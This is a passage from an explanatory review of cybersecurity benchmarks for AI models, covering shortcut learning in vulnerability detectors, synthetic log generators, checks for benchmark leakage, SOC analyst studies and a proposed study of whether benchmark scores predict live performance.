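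They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. It runs from 0 to 100 and depends heavily on how common vulnerabilities are. If a fraction *p* of the functions are vulnerable, a program that flags every function has an F1 score of 100 × 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The last column gives this score for comparison:

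| Test code | Share vulnerable | LineVul, trained on Juliet | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet (synthetic) | 37% | 94.5 | 54 |
| Devign (real) | 46% | 54.0 | 63 |
| BigVul (real) | 6% | 10.7 | 11 |
| ICVul (real) | 41% | 51.2 | 58 |
| VentiVul (recent flaws in Linux and Chromium) | 2% | 4.4 | 4 |

Much of LineVul's drop from 94.5 to 4.4 comes from the rarity of vulnerable functions in VentiVul. A fairer comparison is with a baseline that flags every function. LineVul was far better than that baseline on synthetic code, but no better, or barely better, on real code.

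Another of their tests shows more directly that the model wasn't responding to the flaws. VentiVul contains 263 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and the developers' fixed version. Tossing a coin for each function would label both correctly in 25% of pairs. LineVul did so in only four pairs, or 1.5%, because it usually flagged both versions. Four open language models from 2024 and early 2025 did little better, scoring at most 5.8%, though stronger models have come out since.

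A detector trained on real code can also do poorly on other datasets. When Lu and Lagaisse trained LineVul on BigVul, a dataset of real code, it scored 91 on BigVul, 13 on ICVul and 2 on Devign. Each dataset has its own regularities, and the datasets also differ in size, labelling, choice of projects and origin, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

Earlier work suggests some of the reasons. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues found that 69% of the Juliet samples were duplicates after one detector's preprocessing. As a result, many test samples could also have been in the training data. Duplicates can't be the whole explanation, since Lu and Lagaisse removed them and LineVul still scored 94.5 on Juliet. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that, in one function a detector had correctly flagged, the lines that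 most influenced the detector had nothing to do with the flaw.

Inserting flaws into real code may not solve the problem. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark made this way, warns that the insertions may leave sudden changes of style that models can pick up. The same could happen if a designer pasted generated attack lines into a real log.

### What current log generators do

In May 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, presented EvidenceForge, an open-source program that generates logs for training analysts and testing detection software. Many older generators write each type of log separately, so a process in one log may be missing from another. EvidenceForge first creates one record of each event, with a single time, process number and login number, and derives every log entry for the event from that record.

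EvidenceForge also adds the events that must come first. For example, a computer has to look up a named server's address before connecting to it, so the program records the lookup too. The user specifies where the network sensors are, and the program leaves out any connection that no sensor would have detected. Traffic between two machines in the same office may therefore leave no network record, as in a real company whose sensors don't cover the whole network.

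For background activity, EvidenceForge simulates backups, web browsing and harmless events that look suspicious. It doesn't spread user activity evenly over time, as the failed-login generator does, but uses a *Hawkes process*, in which each event makes another more likely for a short while. In its usual form, the expected rate of events at time *t* is:

> λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the base rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times *tᵢ*. Suppose a user has a base rate of 6 commands an hour, α is 60 per hour and β is 120 per hour. The first command after a quiet period raises the rate from 6 to 66, and this increase falls to about a third of its initial size within 30 seconds. Each command triggers α/β = 0.5 more commands on average, so the long-run rate is 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 an hour, mostly in bursts.

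These features address real weaknesses, but not the ones in the DARPA data. Cisco Talos argues that analysts recognise synthetic logs because they lack a coherent chain of events. Mahoney and Chan's detector exploited a simpler flaw, which was that background values stayed within a narrow range and attacks fell outside it. A coherent log could still have this flaw. In EvidenceForge, the attack comes from a scripted storyline and most of the background comes from a separate part of the program, so it would be worth checking whether the two differ in ways unrelated to the attack.

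Cisco Talos is describing its own tool and does not report measuring how realistic the output is. The tool gives users a short automated quality check after each run, and the company concedes that no purely synthetic dataset will fool an experienced analyst every time.

Microsoft, also writing about its own work in May 2026, compared three ways to have language models write attack logs from a description of what the attacker did. The first used a series of expert-written prompts. In the second, three agents worked in a loop in which one wrote the log, another criticised it and a third suggested improvements. The third used reinforcement learning, with a model rewarded for matching real records.

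For the first two methods, Microsoft measured *recall*, the share of records from a real or staged attack that had a match in the generated log. It used a language model to identify matches by comparing the process, the process that started it and the meaning of the command. The test used ten of Microsoft's own attack simulations and two public collections. Prompting alone gave inconsistent results, and the loop of agents greatly improved recall on all three datasets. Microsoft concluded that reinforcement learning was promising but would need much more labelled data.

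Recall is a weak test of realism. If a generated log matches eight of the ten records a real attack left, its recall is 80%, even if it also contains 90 absurd records. The matching is also lenient, since a bare program name counts as a match for the program's full path. Microsoft acknowledges that the agents' logs still differ noticeably from real ones in file paths, command arguments and service names, which limits their use for testing detection software. A benchmark that put such attack records into a real background would have much the same problem as the DARPA data.

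### Checks for a benchmark team

The easiest check is to run some crude rules on the benchmark before testing any model. For the failed-login item, these would include picking the busiest address and always answering "yes". Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector is a rule of this kind, and Lincoln Laboratory could have run something similar before releasing the data. But people find only the shortcuts they think of, and a model might combine 20 weak clues, none of which would stand out alone. Training a small classifier on many simple features, such as line counts and the time of the last entry, would catch some of these combinations. A high score from a simple rule does not always reveal a flaw, because counting failures per address is also a simple rule, and it is the one the item is supposed to test.

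Another check is to ask the question without the log. A model that guesses should get the full answer right about once in 508 attempts. A much higher score means that the wording gives away the answer or that the model has seen the items before. For the yes-or-no half, chance is 50%, and 100 items give a margin of error of about 10 points, so a small leak would go unnoticed. This check also misses every shortcut in the log itself, such as picking the busiest address. The team can look for those by supplying the log without the question. If a model asked to name the most suspicious address usually gives the right one, it hardly needs the host and the hour in the question.

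A classifier that tries to separate real records from generated ones tests realism more directly. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means it can't tell them apart. *A metrics based look at disk images* (2025) uses a related idea to define the realism of copied computer disks. Its model is inspired by security games, in which an opponent tries to distinguish two things. However, low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak, and high accuracy may reflect harmless differences such as made-up host names. Logs from two real companies would also be easy to tell apart, so the team should measure the classifier's accuracy on those for comparison. The check also requires real logs, which are hard to obtain.

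Göbel, Baier and Breitinger argue in *Data for Digital Forensics* that there is no definitive answer to how realistic synthetic data is. A benchmark team can ask a narrower question: whether irrelevant differences between records give away the answer. It can train a classifier to separate attack records from background records within the generated log, using only fields that should be irrelevant, such as the time-to-live counter or the client's port number. If the classifier succeeds, the log contains a shortcut, even if every record looks real.

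Shuffling fields tests whether a particular model relies on such a shortcut. Testers swap the port numbers among the log lines, which leaves the right answer unchanged, and run the model again. If its score falls, it may have been using the ports. But shuffling can produce impossible records, such as one connection with two different ports, which might confuse a model that had been reasoning properly. Shuffling can also miss shortcuts. If port numbers and process numbers both identify the attacker, shuffling only one may not lower the score.

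The team can also change only the detail that should determine the answer, as in Lu and Lagaisse's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. For the failed-login item, it could make two copies of a log in which the top address logs in successfully once, then change that success to a failure in one copy. A model earns credit only if it answers "yes" for one copy and "no" for the other. Pairs test whether the model notices this change, but not whether it could find the login in a more realistic log.

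Finally, some items should have no answer. The team could create a tie between two addresses or delete the host's records for half of the hour, and accept only a reply that explains the problem. SecLog-Bench's label for insufficient evidence serves a similar purpose. These items expose models that always name an address, but they can also be too regular. If every unanswerable log is unusually short, a model can learn to refuse short logs. If a fifth of the items are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 20%. The team should therefore report separately how often each model refuses items that do have an answer.

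## Do scores on generated questions predict performance on analysts' work?

A benchmark can be free of shortcuts and still test something that analysts rarely need. Evidence about what they need is scarce, because security operations centres (SOCs) handle confidential data and seldom open their records to researchers. One exception is *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3,090 requests that 45 analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems.

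### What analysts asked a language model

Three researchers labelled each request by its wording, its subject and the task behind it. To check that they used the labels in the same way, all three labelled the same 310 requests. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for wording, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task. They then divided up the remaining requests and checked one another's labels. The most common tasks were:

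| Task | Share of requests | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, analyse or write a command | 31% | "what does [x] do" |
| Write or edit text | 22% | "make this better" |
| Explain or write code, scripts and search patterns | 11% | "what does this script do" |

Only about 4% of requests were for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. About 41% of requests had no follow-up. The rest formed 532 conversations, three-quarters of which contained two or three requests.

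These requests resemble template questions in that the analyst had already found the suspicious command, pasted it in and decided what to ask. The main difference is that the failed-login question has one correct address, while there are many good ways to explain a command or improve a paragraph, and no program can compute an answer key for "make this better". A template could test part of the command explanation task, for example by asking which file a command deletes.

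The study can't show how much analysts would value help with searching logs. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so they could hardly ask it to count failed logins across a customer's network. The participants were volunteers from one company, and one of them sent about 600 of the requests, although excluding that person didn't change the two most common tasks. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or led to better decisions.

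More recent tools do more of the investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Analysts can inspect, redirect or revise its work and remain responsible for closing each case. They wanted different amounts of detail and structured their reports differently, and a single answer key can't easily accommodate these differences.

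### Benchmarks that give less help

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark with 229 questions about 25 incidents, taken from websites that train junior analysts, and a separate set of 135 alerts that a model must sort into real attacks and false alarms. The team rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" reveals that somebody scanned the network's ports and that one address was responsible. In the new version, the model must say whether there is any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address did it. The team also removed the names of attackers' tools, the number of items to find, and questions that required outside knowledge.

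The model can still tell from the new questions where to look. "Yes" is also probably the right answer to nearly all the new yes-or-no questions, because all 25 incidents are real attacks and the original questions were about things that did happen. Adding questions about things that didn't happen would fix this imbalance.

Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models. The newest, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did much better than models from the previous 18 months, especially on complex incidents, but still had a lot of room for improvement. The team confirmed the findings on "live" tasks, which they chose because the tasks were newer than the models' training data. These tasks were newly published exercises rather than a SOC's own cases.

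AuditBench, the log benchmark by Anand and colleagues, assumes that an analyst already has an alert or some other starting point, and gives a model an extract from a machine's logs. The model must do one of four tasks: decide whether the alert is real, work out how an intruder secured lasting access, find connections that would let the intruder control other machines, or find stolen data. It must also say when the activity happened and explain its decision.

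The benchmark's laboratory logs differ considerably from those it takes from DARPA's public OpTC dataset. The difference is clearest in the extracts about lasting access:

| | Laboratory | OpTC |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 5 | 4 |
| Length of each extract | 5 to 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Log lines, after preprocessing | 140 to 437 | 262 to 3,845 |
| Lines per second | 0.4 to 0.8 | 13 to 192 |

Part of this gap may come from different recording software. But Anand and colleagues also kept other deliberate user activity off the laboratory machines during each attack, so there was less harmless activity for a model to mistake for the attack. A good score on the laboratory logs alone would therefore be weak evidence that a model would do well on logs from busy machines.

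False alarms were the main problem for the five models Anand and colleagues tested. Several models did well at finding stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual file or program names and bursts of activity seemed to trigger many of these errors. Larger models didn't always do better than smaller ones, and some changes to the prompt helped one model and hurt another. Anand and colleagues therefore warn against using the benchmark to rank models without testing different prompts and data formats.

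### A correct verdict and an incomplete investigation

SIR-Bench, by Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, tests whether an agent investigates an alert or merely repeats it. For each simulated incident, security engineers listed facts that an investigator should discover beyond the alert, such as which files an intruder opened with stolen credentials. The team's own agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but found only 41.9% of these facts.

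Scoring only the verdict would not have shown this gap, but the method used to score findings may exaggerate it. A program counts a fact as found if the agent's wording overlaps enough with the engineers' wording, so an agent that words the fact very differently may get no credit. The program's judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91.3% of findings.

The results for false alarms contain an inconsistency:

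| Type of incident | Real attacks recognised | False alarms dismissed | Number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% | 59 |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 112 |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 75 |
| Running a malicious file | 96.3% | 47.8% | 73 |

By these percentages, the agent dismissed 219 of the 319 false alarms, or 68.7%. The paper's overall figure is 73.4%, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms, so the agent is within that range at 73.4% but just below it at 68.7%. The comparison is rough either way, because the human figures come from operational records rather than the benchmark's own incidents.

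Even an accurate score can give the wrong impression of how an agent would perform on live work, because real attacks make up 60% of the benchmark. At the published overall rates, 84% of the alerts that the agent calls attacks are real attacks. If only 100 of 10,000 alerts in a SOC were real attacks, the same agent would recognise 97 of them but also raise 2,633 false alarms, so 3.6% of the alerts it passed on would be real attacks.

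*SecRespond* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that depend on alerts. It gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud machines, along with security alerts and scan results, and asked them to report the intrusions and weaknesses and write a plan to fix them. The models reliably found problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines.

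### Raw logs and no question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) also removes the question. It starts with recordings of 106 attack procedures on Windows machines. A program shifts the times, disguises the names and combines the recordings into simulated campaigns. The model gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records and has to report the exact time of every malicious event. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the model also receives a briefing on the threat and can make up to 50 queries.

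In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of five models but found only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every *tactic* (an attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it for any.

A larger run in the same month covered 11 models, and again none passed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events at an average cost of $17.98 per run, while GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07. One news report, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026), gave a much higher figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. Both figures can be right if the 46% figure gives every tactic equal weight. For example, a model that finds nine of ten events for one tactic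 and 20 of 990 for another averages 46% per tactic but finds only 2.9% of all events.

Neither figure measures how often the model would have stopped an attack. An analyst doesn't need to list every malicious event, because one suspicious login can be enough to start an investigation. The answer key comes from existing detection rules, so it may omit malicious events they don't cover. A better measure for a SOC would be the share of campaigns in which the model found enough evidence, early enough, for someone to act.

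The benchmark's developers also have a commercial interest in the result. Ambuj Kumar, one of its three authors, is chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations. Williams reports Kumar's claim that language models need a sophisticated surrounding system and that Simbian's own reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites. That figure isn't comparable with the benchmark scores, because accuracy can depend on the share of alerts that are false. If 99% were false, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99% accurate.

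Kumar's general point about the surrounding system is plausible. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test that gave four models an alert and a summary of network logs. The models missed every real attack, and one called everything harmless. The results changed when the researchers put the same models into a structured workflow. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its tools and instructions, and a SOC that uses different tools or instructions may get different results.

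The Cyber Defense Benchmark also differs from other benchmarks in its logs, models and scoring, so its low scores can't be attributed entirely to the missing question. ExCyTIn-Bench provides a cleaner comparison, in which GPT-4o's average reward without the alert tables was less than half its average with only those tables. All these tests are at least several months old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of December 2026.

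### Testing people with injected attacks

Researchers can test human teams with synthetic attacks too. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that works much like a template generator. It stores recordings of attack stages, such as a port scan or a break-in, and fills in the attacker's and victim's addresses. It then combines the stages into a full attack and injects it into the network traffic that a SOC monitors. Because the injected attack is known, the analysts' reports can be checked against it.

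To test the method, Rosso and colleagues had 124 students, in 63 groups, play the role of analysts. The students used a copy of a university's real SOC, with recorded traffic from the university as background. About half the groups worked with the default set of detection rules. For the others, the researchers had switched off 14% of the rules. These rules raised alerts about things the university didn't care about, such as the use of chat software.

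Each group had 50 minutes to find two attacks. One imitated Mirai, malicious software that guesses passwords, and raised several serious alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the mail program Exim and raised only one. Neither attack triggered any of the rules that the researchers had switched off. The published counts and percentages imply these results:

| Attacks found | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
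|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| Exim | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Both | 1 (3%) | 7 (23%) |
| Neither | 14 (44%) | 9 (29%) |

Groups with fewer irrelevant alerts were more likely to find the Exim attack, which was harder to notice. The difference was 27 percentage points, but its size is very uncertain because the margin of error is about 23 points. As they had expected, Rosso and colleagues saw no significant difference in how well groups that found an attack worked out its stages, but there were too few groups to rule out a substantial one. For example, one of nine groups with the default rules recognised the port scan in the Exim attack, compared with four of 17 with fewer rules.

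The experiment's answer key had familiar problems. The Mirai attack ended with the victim's machine scanning the internal network. Nine of the 22 groups that reported the attack described this as movement to other machines, which the researchers counted as wrong, although it was a reasonable interpretation. Of the 162 reports, 114 were about something other than the injected attacks. The researchers had checked the main alerts in the background traffic and found no sign of a real attack, but they couldn't rule one out.

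The students had little experience and knew that there would be at least one attack, so their detection rates don't apply to professionals. The experiment does show that synthetic attacks can reveal the effect of a small change in a SOC, including on people. A question about failed logins couldn't have done this, because the students would have known from it which machine and hour to examine.

### Narrow skills and whole investigations

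The best argument for narrow questions is that they help locate a failure. If an agent misses an intrusion in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, it may have searched the wrong records, written a faulty query, misread the result or given up too early. According to Black Hat MEA, some models stopped before using all their queries because they treated the task as finished. The failed-login question tests little besides filtering and counting, so a model that keeps getting it wrong probably has a problem with one of those.

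Narrow questions can also test explanations suggested by broader benchmarks. Anand and colleagues suspect that unusual names make models too likely to report a threat. A generator could produce pairs of logs that differ only in whether a harmless program has an ordinary or an unusual name. If a model's verdict often changed with the name, that would confirm their explanation, and developers could use the pairs to check whether a new version had fixed the problem.

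SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security software company SentinelOne, argues in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that such tests leave out most of the job. It reviewed four benchmarks, including ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval, and objects that all of them treat security as a set of isolated questions. The test designers have already decided what to ask, and often which evidence is relevant, and these decisions are the hardest parts of an analyst's work. None of the four benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect or contain an attack.

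Results from SIR-Bench and *SecRespond* support this objection. An agent can reach the right verdict without finding most of the relevant facts, and agents that handle alerts well can miss attacks that triggered no alert. The evidence from eSentire supports it less, since analysts there mostly used GPT-4 for short, isolated requests. Narrow tests may be quite informative about an assistant that explains commands on demand, but much less so about an agent that investigates on its own.

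Some of the other criticisms no longer apply to the whole field. SentinelLABS complains that wrong answers carry no real penalty and wants tests in which admitting uncertainty can be the best response. DIA-Bench and DFIR-Metric deduct points for wrong answers, and SecLog-Bench has a label for insufficient evidence. SentinelLABS also argues that skill in coding and mathematics brings minimal direct gains in security work. Newer general-purpose models score much higher than older ones on SIABench, which suggests that general progress helps with investigations, although the newer models may also have had more training on security.

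A model can score well on narrow questions and still investigate poorly, because errors accumulate across steps. Suppose an investigation requires six steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the investigation, the model completes only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of investigations. A good agent might correct some of its mistakes, which would raise the figure. But the calculation assumes that every step is tested, and no common template tests whether a model stops searching at the right time.

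Low scores on narrow questions are therefore more useful than high ones, because a model that counts failed logins perfectly may still be a poor investigator. If a model can't count them, it shouldn't run investigations that depend on such counts unless a program does the counting.

### Has anyone tested the link?

None of the studies above measures *predictive validity*, the extent to which a test score predicts later performance in the real task. To measure it, researchers would have to test AI systems on generated questions and then track the same systems' results in live security work, and such a study may not exist yet.

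Some studies come close to testing this. Begimher and colleagues write that SIR-Bench scores strongly correlate with the judgement of human experts, but they compared how people and a program scored the same reports, not how scores relate to results in live work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 trial in which Microsoft tested its own security assistant with 149 novices. Those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate, but participants knew whether they had it. IT Brief UK reports on another trial with 148 people and simulated alerts, which the AI security company Dropzone AI supported. Random assignment makes such trials good evidence about whether a tool helps, but neither trial compared several AI systems' benchmark scores with how much each system helped.

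Live experiments are hard to arrange. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* aimed to disturb the analysts as little as possible, so it judged controlled experiments infeasible in the SOC and relied on observation. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, announces a follow-up to the eSentire research with two years of data, including outcomes. The follow-up should reveal more about how analysts benefit from GPT-4, but data on one model can't show whether systems with higher scores perform better on analysts' work.

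A study that avoids most of these problems could work as follows:

1. Choose about 30 AI systems from several developers, with a wide range of ability. Fix each system's model, tools and instructions for the whole study.
2. Test them on generated questions, using many templates for each skill, and publish the predictions before the live part begins.
3. Inject about 100 varied attacks into a working SOC's data at random times. Give every system the same alerts and logs as the analysts, but don't show its output to them.
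4. Record each system's queries and tool calls, so that reviewers can check whether it really looked up the evidence it cites.
5. Remove the systems' names and recognisable formatting from their reports, mix in reports by human analysts, and have two experienced reviewers judge each one.
6. Compare the scores on generated questions with missed attacks, false alarms and the time to a correct decision.

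Some of what is needed to test this already exists. Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, places a simulated intrusion in a live installation of its own product, records every tool call a model makes and has the results judged blind. Reviewers could draw their criteria from the checklist in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which is based partly on interviews with 15 SOC practitioners from eight organisations and covers points such as the root cause of an incident and the systems affected.

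The number of systems tested matters more than the number of questions. Suppose the correlation between systems' scores on generated questions and their performance on analysts' work is 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With ten systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89. This range includes 0, so the scores might not predict performance at all. With 30 systems, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.79. It would be wider if the models were closely related, because related models add less information than independent ones.

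With the 100 attacks, each system's detection rate would have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. A system that finds only the easy attacks could have a short average decision time, so it would be fairer to compare the share of all attacks that each system correctly identifies within, say, 30 minutes. Missed attacks would then lower a system's score.

A high correlation could also arise simply because better models do better at everything. The researchers should therefore check whether scores on generated questions add anything to a general measure of ability. Suppose these scores have a correlation of 0.7 with live results, and the general measure has a correlation of 0.8 with both. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is:

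> (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

In that case, a SOC choosing between models would learn almost as much from the general measure alone.

Hiding the systems' output from the analysts keeps the comparison fair and avoids interfering with the response to real attacks, but the study then measures only how each system performs alone. At eSentire, analysts mainly wanted explanations that would help them decide for themselves. They might benefit from a system that finds the right records even if its verdicts are often wrong, and they might stop checking the work of a system that is usually right. To test for these effects, the researchers would need a further stage in which they randomly assign cases to analysts working with different systems, or with none, and measure the analysts' decisions.
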